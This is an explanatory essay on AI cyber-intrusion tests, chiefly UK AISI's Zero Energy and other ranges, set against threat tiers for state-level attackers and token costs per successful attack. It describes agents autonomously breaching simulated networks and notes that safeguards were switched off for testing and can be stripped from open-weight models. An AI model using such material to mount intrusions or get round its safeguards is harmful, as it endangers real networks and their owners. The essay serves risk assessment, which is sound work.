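# What AI intrusion tests leave out: budget, zero-days, infrastructure, persistence and access in the definition of state-level attackers

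## What AI intrusion tests measure

An intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer network. The intruder gets onto one machine, looks around, and steals passwords or exploits software flaws to move to other machines until he reaches what he came for, such as documents, money or control of equipment. Since about 2023, governments, AI companies and security firms have tested how much of this work an AI agent can do. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools. It issues a command, reads the result and picks the next command, continuing for many steps without a person directing each one.

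The more demanding tests take place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks. The testers give the agent a goal, such as a file to copy or a password to recover, and a token budget. Tokens are the fragments of text, roughly a short word each, that a language model reads and writes. The budget caps how many tokens, and therefore how much computing, the agent may use in one attempt. The network contains weaknesses for the agent to find, often ordinary ones such as an easily guessed password or an outdated program. Zero-days, which are rarer, are software vulnerabilities unknown to the vendor. No patch exists for them, so even a diligent owner is exposed to anyone who has found one.

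AI intrusion tests mostly measure skill. They resemble a safe-cracking contest in which the organisers supply the safe and the tools, and no guard is present. A contestant who opens the safe in twenty minutes has real ability, perhaps more than most burglars. But a burglar also has to find out which house contains a safe worth opening and get inside. She needs a car that the police can't trace to her, and money to live on while she watches the street. To come back every month for a year, she also needs the owner never to notice.

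A network attacker's non-skill attributes are the things other than technical ability that make it more capable, such as money, staff, stockpiles of zero-days, servers to attack from, time, inside access and legal cover. A skill test is an intrusion test that scores technical progress while the tester supplies or ignores these attributes. Analysts rank attackers in threat tiers by both ability and resources, and states reach the top on both. AI agents have recently done very well on skill tests, but whether this brings them close to a state's level depends on how much of a state's advantage the tests leave out.

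### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, often before their release. In 2023, most tests of this kind asked a model questions and graded its answers. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that the institute often had only a short time with each model, so it committed early to automated testing and switched to capture-the-flag tasks. These are puzzles in which the solver breaks into a small system and retrieves a hidden piece of text, the flag. By spring 2026 the puzzles were becoming too easy. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time, whereas no model had completed one before April 2025.

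A capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill at a time, whereas an attack on a company involves dozens of steps across many machines. AISI turned to cyber ranges to test these longer attacks. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* includes AISI's thanks to the security company for designing and building them.

The Last Ones simulates a corporate network with four subnets and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from The Last Ones, describes a chain of 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The agent surveys the network, exploits flaws, steals credentials, moves between machines and reverse-engineers a program. AISI estimates that a human expert would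 need 20 hours for the whole chain. The agent works from a machine with standard security-testing tools and may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. That is far more than fits in a model's context window, so the software around the model condenses the earlier record as the attempt goes on.

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, averaged 16 of the 32 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview, from April, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned that this failure reveals little about the model's skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range.

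The institute then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be luck, but the rise across several models is harder to explain that way. The Decoder reported that in a later AISI comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the range.

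These scores depend on computing as well as skill. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that it would have got further with a larger budget. The effect is clearer on the institute's narrow suite of self-contained tasks, where the limit is normally 2.5 million tokens. Under that cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. When AISI lifted the cap, the same model solved the sixth every time as well. When a run on a range stalls, AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

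### A hardened network that nobody was watching

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were easy targets. AISI described them as small, undefended networks and promised harder ones. The hardest so far is Zero Energy. AISI published the results in December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

Zero Energy simulates a fictional company with commercial research to protect. Its office, administration and research systems sit in separate parts of the network, so taking over the office computers does not give an attacker control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further protections, including single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software that looks for malicious activity on each machine). AISI spent five months building the range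 with SpecterOps. Unlike the designers of the earlier ranges, they planted no route to the goal. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's computer security authority, reviewed the design and found no complete route either, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

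That prediction was wrong. The goal was to recover one administrator credential for the research systems, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come close to completing The Last Ones, failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, less than AISI had allowed each attempt in the spring. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

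So the spring results are out of date as a measure of skill. Zero Energy largely answers the objection, reasonable in April, that an agent might only be following a trail someone had laid for it. It is a much weaker test of how agents fare against defenders. The endpoint protection ran automatically, but no security team, human or AI, monitored or responded to alarms. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects credentials, because it worked badly inside nested virtual machines. The systems also lacked patches from September 2026 onward.

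*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate short tasks. The average success rate rose from 94% for Sol to 100% for Astra on simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection. Irregular still judged that offensive use of Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, though the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Scores on short tasks don't measure how long an agent would last in a network that people are monitoring, but these results are a reason not to assume that success on an unmonitored test range carries over to a monitored one.

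### What the tester supplies and what the score leaves out

A granted resource is something a real attacker must obtain but the tester provides. Other things are either missing from the test or present but don't affect the score. The table compares AISI's ranges with a real operation.

| Item | Granted or unscored | On AISI's ranges | In a real operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way into the network | Granted | The agent starts with network access | Someone breaks in, deceives an employee or buys access |
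| Attack machines and tools | Granted | A ready machine with security-testing software | Someone rents or hijacks servers and hides the connection |
| Computing | Granted | AISI pays, for failures as well as successes | The attacker pays |
| The model | Granted | For Zero Energy, AISI had the safeguards off | The attacker gets round the safeguards or uses a model without them |
| Target and goal | Granted | AISI chooses both | Someone works out whom to attack and what is worth taking |
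| Weaknesses | Granted on the earlier ranges | Designers planted a route, except in Zero Energy | The attacker finds or buys a way through |
| Alerts | Unscored | Setting one off costs nothing | One alert can end the operation |
| Defenders | Unscored | Nobody responds | A team can cut off machines and change passwords |
| Attribution | Unscored | Nobody investigates who did it | Victims and governments may trace, expose or prosecute the attacker |
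| Staying in afterwards | Unscored | The run ends at the goal | A spy may need access for months or years |

Of the resources granted to the models, initial access most directly affects what the scores mean. AISI provided it deliberately on The Last Ones and partly by accident on Zero Energy, where a router misconfiguration that its checks had missed let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into a machine on the outer edge, though they still had no login. AISI calls this a position of "assumed compromise" in a passage that Mathur quotes at length in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The next version will have one starting point outside the network and one inside, and comparing the scores should give some idea of how much the foothold helps. For now, 12 successes out of 12 measure how well the model continues an intrusion, not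 how often it could begin one.

The tests also give the attacker a model without safeguards, which is easy to overlook. AISI disabled the cyber safeguards on both Astra models for its tests, while someone using the public version would face refusals and monitoring. These obstacles may not last, because anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

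The tests do not measure what happens after an attacker reaches the goal. TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore* notes that Zero Energy stopped at the credential, and that nobody checked whether the models could go on to steal data or damage systems. The longest GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted about 59 hours. A spy who had just obtained that credential would be near the start of the job and would still have to read and copy data and stay hidden.

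Some simplifications, however, make the test harder for the agent. Zero Energy had no real users to deceive, no cloud services and no forgotten old machines, all of which can give an intruder openings in a real company. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh observes that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. AISI also thinks that better software around the model, a larger budget or human steering could improve the results, and it treats its findings as a minimum. A poorly defended company where nobody reads the alerts may well be an easier target than the range. The tests provide little evidence about organisations with competent security teams.

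AISI has been careful about this. In April it concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself once someone had gained access to the network. It added that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. In May it wrote that its evidence did not show how these capabilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems. By December it was making a stronger claim about skill, that the Astra models could autonomously compromise a simulated, hardened network with no known attack path. But Mathur quotes the institute as writing that an attacker would still have to obtain initial access and "avoid or outpace" any team that was monitoring and responding.

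The NCSC makes nearly the same distinction. Haigh said that the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, according to Help Net Security.

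Events outside the laboratory do not yet show how much the missing resources matter. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This could be because attackers lacked something other than skill, but effective safeguards on the public model or unnoticed intrusions would explain it equally well. In December Engadget reported that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had lost some of its online services for days after an "AI-powered hack", which could mean anything from an agent working alone to a group of people using a chatbot.

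## How threat tiers define a top-level attacker

How much these missing resources matter depends on which attacker the AI agent has to match. People often describe that attacker only as "state-level" or "well-resourced". In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected every description of an attacker from the safety policies of twelve AI developers. On cyberattacks, Google DeepMind referred to "well-resourced state actors" and Microsoft to "a well-resourced and expert actor". A tester can't tell from either phrase how many people such an attacker employs, how much it can spend or how long it can wait.

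Threat tiers define attackers more exactly. A US defence committee published a ranking of attackers in 2013, and the research organisation RAND published another in 2024. Zhang proposes using six separate scales instead of a single ranking. The three approaches differ on what a top-level attacker needs besides skill.

### From borrowed code to full state power

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, studied whether American military systems would keep working under cyberattack. Its 2013 report, *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, ranks attackers by their skill and the breadth of their resources in six tiers, grouped into three bands of two. Attackers in the lowest band exploit vulnerabilities that are already public, those in the middle band discover new ones, and those in the highest band create them. The report also gives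 each tier a nominal investment, which is roughly what an attacker must spend to operate at that tier.

Tier I attackers run malicious code that other people wrote. The board gave a phishing email from an unknown sender as an example, and thought that many people in this tier want to brag as much as to do damage. Starting out was cheap, with ready-made attack kits selling at the time for $40 to $4,000. Tier II attackers can write their own tools, but only for publicly known vulnerabilities, and they usually want something specific, such as a company's financial data. Tier III attackers find their own zero-days and are good at hiding their software deep inside an operating system. They steal data from executives and other key users and sell it to criminals.

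Up to Tier III, the ranking depends mainly on skill. The board described attackers in Tiers III and IV as better funded than those below them, but the definition of Tier III doesn't exclude one talented person working alone. Tier IV consists of criminal or state organisations whose well-funded professionals work in teams to discover vulnerabilities and build exploits for them. The board placed Flame, a complex piece of malware that had recently come to light, in this tier because writing it had most likely taken a professional team with a good budget. A Tier III attacker might reach Tier IV without learning anything new, but would need colleagues and money.

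Tier V attackers are states that create vulnerabilities in products that would otherwise be well protected. They influence a commercial product while its maker is designing or manufacturing it, or tamper with it on the way to the customer. Skill at breaking into networks does not by itself give an attacker access to a factory. The Defense Science Board's historical example of work at the top two tiers is a Soviet operation that put listening devices inside typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow. The board wrote that Tier V and VI attackers can invest billions of dollars and years of time.

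Tier VI attackers are states that combine hacking with all their other military and intelligence capabilities, including spies who bribe or blackmail people and agents who get physically close to the equipment. The board conceded that such methods might get into almost any target, given enough time. But each operation is slow and expensive, so the board distinguished Tier VI attackers by whether they have the funding, people and equipment to run many at once. Suppose two countries can both tamper with a shipment of computers. If one can run only one such operation every few years, while the other runs dozens at a time and places spies in the organisations that receive the computers, the second belongs in a higher tier even if its engineers are no better. The board thought only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, had the capabilities of the top two tiers.

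The ranking was meant to guide how the military prepared for each tier. The task force judged that well-executed defences could stop Tiers I and II, but that the military would also have to plan for the consequences of a breach by Tiers III and IV. In its view, the military could not fully defend itself against Tiers V and VI, and so would have to deter them.

An attacker's tier is hard to infer from its behaviour. The board notes that high-tier attackers use the simplest method that works, which hides them among the many lesser attackers and avoids exposing their best techniques. An intrusion that begins with a guessed password could therefore be the work of a teenager or an intelligence service. The board also notes that lower-tier attackers can do serious damage. The Pentagon's red teams, the staff who play the attacker in exercises, worked in small groups for short periods with tools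 anyone could download. They typically caused so much disruption that the organisers had to restart the exercise without the cyberattack.

A tier is therefore best understood as the resources an attacker can fall back on when easy methods fail. Breaking into a weakly defended target reveals little about those resources, whether the intruder is a government or an AI agent on a test range.

The board also notes that a state may employ a criminal gang or other outside group as a proxy, which gives a middle-tier proxy access to higher-tier capabilities. So an attacker's tier can depend on whom it works for. By the same reasoning, an AI agent working for a state could draw on that state's spies and servers, regardless of what it could do alone.

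### RAND's single scale

RAND (2024) studied a narrower problem, how well an AI company should protect its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The levels rank operations, so the same country can appear at more than one level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses the definitions unchanged to study how to protect research ideas.

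| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure | Prior access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal | None |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | None, except for insiders |
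| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, spying, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Not specified |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, plus the same kinds of state resources | Developed over decades |

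Skill rises from level to level, but the other columns rise much faster. If "several months" means six and "years" means two, the labour is 5 person-years at OC3, 100 at OC4 and 2,000 at OC5. The budget grows by a factor of 100,000 between OC2 and OC5. Many of the extra people would not be hackers, because the two highest levels also require experience in human intelligence and physical operations.

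The budget covers only the specific operation, and the infrastructure already exists when the operation begins, so a newcomer with $10 million could not buy everything that a state brings to a $10 million operation. RAND also notes that a state's marginal cost for one more attack is far below the full cost of developing the capability.

RAND also treats volume differently from the Defense Science Board, which places a state in its highest tier for running many difficult operations at once. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it reserves OC5 for the handful of operations they care about most, in which a state concentrates exceptional resources on one target. An attacker whose main strength is volume would therefore look more formidable under the board's definition, provided each operation also used the full range of state methods.

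An operation belongs to a level if it is "roughly less capable than or comparable to" what the described team could do, so the headcount indicates capability, and an attacker can qualify with fewer people. This matters for AI agents because someone with excellent software and no staff could in principle match ten experienced professionals who have months to work. Skill and automation might replace much of the labour, but it is harder to see how they could replace legal cover or a government's ability to intercept communications.

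RAND's scale combines an attacker's funding, expertise, size, infrastructure and access to the target into five levels, each of which includes every capacity of the levels below it. RAND pairs these with five levels of security so that a defender can match protection to threat. The third security level, for example, should probably stop OC3 operations. An attacker who is strong in one respect and weak in another does not fit any level well. RAND acknowledges this limitation and describes its levels as thresholds along a continuum. It advises readers to pick the level that fits best, then adjust their defences where the attacker they fear differs from the description. The names of the levels are only illustrations and the definitions take precedence, so working for a government does not by itself put an operation at OC4.

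Insiders are hard to place in these tiers. A disgruntled senior researcher may act alone and spend almost nothing, which looks like OC1, but he already has access that an outside gang might try for months to get. RAND puts both in OC3 because robust protection against either takes a similar investment, even though the protective measures only partly overlap. This grouping is sensible for planning a security budget, but it hides the difference in access, which matters most for judging what each attacker can do.

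The top of the scale is the least certain part. The experts rated how feasible 38 attack methods would be at each level, from 1 to 5, against an average technology company with only basic security. Eight methods scored 1 at the three lowest levels but higher at OC4 or OC5, so some appear to be out of reach for everyone except states. However, the experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the levels below, and access to zero-days at scale was among the most disputed items. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted also said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based only on public cases would therefore set the top level too low.

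Expert opinion supports the board's point about simple methods. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the rating exercise for research ideas, the experts considered several methods feasible even at OC1, the bottom of the scale, including using exposed passwords and deceiving employees. These methods, which states can also use, succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes.

### Six scales instead of one

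In a master's capstone at Tsinghua University, Zhang proposes rating separately the attacker attributes that RAND combines. The scheme is not an established standard. Zhang wants developers to write down which attacker they have in mind before they test a model, especially if they plan to release its weights, because they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. The scheme covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks. Its matrix has six rows, one for each attribute, and the tester picks a tier in every row.

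Two of the rows concern skill. The first is misleadingly named "technical sophistication", but it covers skill with AI models. At the lowest level, an attacker types prompts into an existing product. Higher levels involve running one's own copy of a model and building software around it, then altering the model's weights, and finally making breakthroughs that nobody thought possible. Hacking skill belongs under "prior domain knowledge", which has five tiers, from no relevant knowledge to intuitive mastery. A veteran hacker who has only ever used a public chatbot would score at the bottom for technical sophistication and near the top for prior domain knowledge.

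Domain knowledge covers only what the attacker knows without help from AI. Zhang designed the matrix to describe the people who might misuse a model, so the model's own hacking ability has no obvious row. A developer could use the matrix to decide which attacker an intrusion test should imitate, but could not simply enter the agent's score in it.

The remaining four rows are closer to the non-skill attributes:

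- Organisation starts with a single person or a cluster of up to four. The next tiers are a group of about 4 to 12 under informal leadership, one of 12 to 30 with defined roles, and one of 30 to 100 under central command. The highest is an institution of 100 or more whose knowledge survives the departure of individual members.
- Infrastructure has only four tiers. An attacker may have nothing beyond publicly available resources, restricted equipment that somebody else controls, purpose-built equipment of its own, or large facilities that it can sustain.
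- Finance has boundaries at $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million.
- Time has boundaries at one day, one week, one month and six months, and includes preparation.

The financial boundaries are based largely on cases of terrorism and crime. Zhang reports that nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. He puts the cost of the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $900,000 in 2026 prices, and that of the nerve-gas programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo at about $69 million. These cases provide little evidence about the budgets of intelligence services, and Zhang calls the tier above $10 million a preliminary attempt because he found so few data.

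For time, he combined records of how long terrorists spent planning with figures from the security company Mandiant on how long intruders stayed in a network before someone noticed. He acknowledges that planning an attack and staying in a network are different phases of an operation. About 12% of the intrusions in Mandiant's data lasted more than six months, so an attacker probably doesn't have to be a state to reach the highest tier for time.

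Zhang's highest tiers for organisation and finance begin at 100 people and $10 million, which are also the upper limits of RAND's OC4. He makes no further distinctions above those points, so an operation with 150 people and $11 million gets the same marks in those two rows as one with 1,000 people and $1 billion. The matrix separates small attackers from large ones well, but its marks for size and money alone can't distinguish a rich criminal organisation from a state's top-priority operation.

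The matrix's advantage is that it shows an attacker's strengths and weaknesses separately. The disgruntled researcher would score low for organisation and finance but higher for infrastructure, where Zhang counts an insider's position as restricted access. Zhang insists that no single attribute should determine the overall profile. However, the matrix gives no overall ranking. If one attacker has more money and another more patience, it describes both accurately but doesn't place either above the other.

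Filling it in also takes judgement. Zhang describes one example attacker as a gang of five criminals with rented infrastructure and "intermediate" fluency with AI. But he scores their infrastructure as dedicated, a tier he defines by ownership and control, and their fluency as advanced, one tier above intermediate. If Zhang can be off by a tier in two of the six rows of his own scheme, two testing teams could easily describe the same attacker differently.

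### What changes at the top

The table shows what each scheme requires of its strongest attackers. Bold type marks the attributes that determine whether an attacker is in the highest tier. The last column has no bold type because the matrix has a highest tier for each attribute but no overall highest tier.

| Attribute | Defence committee: Tier V to VI | Operational capacity: OC4 to OC5 | Six-attribute matrix: highest tier |
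|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking skill | No new requirement | **Expertise years ahead of the public state of the art** | Intuitive mastery |
| Skill with AI models | Not in the scheme | Not in the scheme | Breakthroughs that widen what is possible |
| Staff and organisation | **Enough people for many operations at once** | **From 100 people to 1,000** | 100 or more people, with lasting institutional knowledge |
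| Money | **Enough for many operations at once** | **From $10 million to $1 billion for one operation** | More than $10 million |
| Infrastructure | **Enough equipment for many operations at once** | **From vast to state-level, developed over decades** | Large facilities that the attacker can sustain |
| Time | Years at both tiers | **From one year to several** | More than six months |
| Spies and physical access | **Full use of spies and close physical access** | **Access developed over decades** | No separate attribute; an insider's position counts as infrastructure |
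| Legal cover | Not a separate criterion | Present at both levels | Not in the scheme |
| Stockpile of zero-days | Not a separate criterion | Not in the definitions | Not a separate attribute |

Under the Defense Science Board's definitions, a Tier V state could reach Tier VI without getting any better at breaking into computers. RAND's OC5 level requires greater skill than OC4, but also more of almost everything else. Legal cover, which a crime syndicate can't acquire through practice, is one of the things that separate a state's ordinary OC4 operations from a syndicate's OC3 operations.

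The schemes largely leave out two attributes that people associate with states, a stockpile of zero-days and persistence. The board considers whether an attacker can discover or create vulnerabilities, but not how many it keeps in store. RAND includes access to zero-days at scale in its list of attack methods but not in its definitions of the levels. Persistence, which means keeping undetected access to a victim over calendar time, is not listed separately either. The time limits in RAND's definitions concern how long people work on an operation, and an attacker could spend two years preparing one and lose its access on the first day. Zhang uses the length of real intrusions only as a rough guide to an attacker's patience.

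## Budget and cost per operation

A state's cyber budget and the price of an AI agent's attempt on a range are both in dollars, but they can't be compared directly because they cover different things. An attacker's programme budget is everything it spends on hacking in a year, including salaries, training, research, servers and failed operations. The full cost of an operation is what an attacker starting from nothing would spend to carry it out. The marginal cost is the extra amount spent by an attacker who already has tools, staff and infrastructure.

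Suppose an intelligence service spends $5 million on a set of hacking tools and uses them in 50 operations, each of which takes another $20,000 of staff time and server rental. If the service ran only one operation, it would cost $5.02 million. The average cost over all 50 is $120,000, and a fifty-first would add $20,000. All of these figures are correct, but comparing one attacker's marginal cost with another's programme budget produces a huge gap that means very little.

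### What states spend, and what the next attack costs them

The cost of an attack's tools, which defenders often use to judge how likely the attack is, can mislead them about states. According to RAND, states routinely develop and maintain these tools and can use them many times. RAND gives the example of a way to take over a computer through the Chrome browser, estimated to cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A company whose secrets are worth $200,000 might conclude that nobody would use such a tool against it. But a state that already owns the tool doesn't have to recover its cost from one victim, so it may still spend a few days of an operator's time on the company.

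Reused tools still add to the cost of each operation, because each use carries some risk that the victim discovers the tool and the vendor repairs the flaw. If that risk is 5% and a replacement costs $500,000, the average loss is $25,000 per operation, on top of staff time. Reuse saves less on OC5 operations, because their dedicated teams can tailor research to one organisation, and that work may be useless against the next. The marginal cost of such an operation is probably much closer to its full cost.

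Few public figures exist for programme budgets. According to RAND, the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020 and a further $2.6 billion to training. RAND does not say how much of this paid for attack and how much for defence. It also cites an allegation that North Korea spends 10 to 20% of its military budget on cyber operations, or about $400 million to $800 million. These figures are too old to show what either country spends in 2026, but they give a sense of scale. The lower North Korean figure is 40 times RAND's ceiling for a single OC4 operation.

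The public figures don't allow anyone outside these governments to work out what one more attack costs them. RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Dividing the $3.7 billion budget by 231 gives $16 million per operation, but the money and the operations belong to different agencies and are nine years apart. A programme budget also pays for research and for tools that nobody has used yet.

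### The price of an attempt on a range

The published cost of an AI agent's attempt is the price of the tokens it uses. When AISI compared open and closed models in 2026, a 100-million-token attempt on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to The Decoder. The open-weight models cost less, at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek V4-Pro, the cheapest model, did less well than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which dates from September 2025.

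Zero Energy provides newer prices. Help Net Security reported a median cost of $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, whose median run took 42.6 hours. Engadget reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of tokens.

These bills are low for the number of tokens used because most of the tokens are repeats. Each time an agent picks its next command, it rereads the record of its earlier steps, and vendors charge much less for text that their systems have recently processed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists prices per million tokens of $8 for new input, $40 for output and $0.40 for repeated (cached) input. AISI's median of $168 for 73.1 million tokens is about $2.30 per million. If AISI paid these prices, at least three quarters of the tokens in a typical run must have been cached input.

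The cost of an attempt depends partly on the vendor's commercial decisions. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less than its predecessor for new input and output, and 60% less for cached input. The median bill on Zero Energy fell by 61% between the two models, so the price cuts may explain between a third and nearly all of the saving. A vendor could also raise its prices, and customers would then pay more for the same skill.

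Token bills can stay modest on real networks too, at least for authorised users. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a trial of frontier models in cyber defence that used £13,000 of tokens across nine government organisations in a month, or about £1,400 each. However, defenders don't have to hide or break in, so the trial is little help in estimating an attacker's other expenses.

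### How the cost grows with the length of the work

An attempt on Zero Energy takes hours, while the operations in RAND's higher levels take months or years. To estimate what longer work would cost, one has to know how quickly the number of tokens rises with the length of a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* examined this using 78 of the institute's own capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. For each task, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any tested model had used to solve it. The results roughly followed a power law:

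tokens needed = c × (human time)^k

Here c is a constant, and the exponent k determines how steeply token use rises with the time a person would need. A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if k is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if k is 0.7. AISI's fitted k was roughly 0.7 to 1.0. The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, fits this reasonably well. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of human work.

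AISI also says, in round numbers, that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. These numbers rise much faster than the fitted exponent implies. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so with k at 1, token use should rise 60-fold. A rise from a thousand tokens to a million is thousandfold, which requires a k of about 1.7. Even reading "thousands" and "millions" loosely doesn't remove the discrepancy. AISI describes the underlying work as forthcoming, so the round numbers are best treated as a rough guide.

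Another AISI result suggests that the steeper figure may reflect a real effect. When the institute raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the length of cyber task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. This sevenfold increase in task length took twenty times the tokens, which corresponds to a k of about 1.5. The 80% figure measures success an operator could count on, whereas the fitted exponent is for the lowest-budget success anyone observed. Reliability on long tasks seems to require a considerably larger budget than an occasional success.

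Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* compares a model's costs to a person's bill, which also doubles when a job takes twice as long. Rising costs alone therefore don't show that a model is struggling. Redwood expects a model's costs to rise in proportion to task length at first, but beyond a certain length, which depends on how capable the model is, further spending improves results little. Redwood illustrates this with invented data, so it is a prediction, but AISI's 80% figures are what one would expect from models that are getting close to that length.

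The exponent has little effect on a day's work but a very large one on a long operation. A six-month OC3 operation takes about 250 weeks of labour. The table shows the token bill if the whole operation were a single task, assuming that one week of work takes a billion tokens, in line with AISI's round numbers, and that a million tokens cost $2.30, as they did for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

| Exponent k | Tokens for 250 weeks of work | Token bill |
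|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 48 billion | $110,000 |
| 1.0 | 250 billion | $575,000 |
| 1.5 | 4 trillion | $9.1 million |

RAND's ceiling for an OC3 operation is $1 million, so tokens alone could cost about a tenth of the budget or nine times as much. These estimates deserve little confidence because they extend the law far beyond the data. AISI noted in May that the longest task in its narrow cyber suite takes a person 12 hours. The fit also leaves out every task that no model solved. If those tasks needed more tokens than the testers allowed, the true line is steeper than the fitted one.

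A real operation also consists of multiple tasks. If an operator could divide it into 250 separate week-long jobs, the total cost would be $575,000 regardless of the exponent. A high exponent therefore gives an operator a strong reason to divide the work, as long as the pieces don't depend heavily on one another.

### From cost per attempt to cost per success

An attacker usually cares about the cost of a successful attack, including the failed attempts along the way. Irregular proposed a measure of this, which AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* defines as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This equals the average cost per attempt divided by the success rate.

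If an attempt costs $85 and three in ten succeed, each success costs $283 on average, or $142 if six in ten succeed. However, $85 was the price of an attempt with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, so its cost per success can't be calculated. An operator could have kept buying those attempts without getting a single complete attack. The price of an attempt is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can afford.

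On Zero Energy, the success rate was so high that the cost per attempt and the cost per success were almost the same. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed, so each success cost about $168. For GPT-6 Astra, counting the interrupted run as a failure gives about $468 per success, if that run cost as much as the others. These figures use the median cost per run, but the calculation strictly requires the average, which a few very long runs would raise. One GPT-6.2 Astra run took almost four times as long as the median.

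These figures are also uncertain because they come from few attempts. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which would put the cost per success at $216. With three successes in ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 65%, so at $85 per attempt, each success could cost from about $130 to nearly $1,300.

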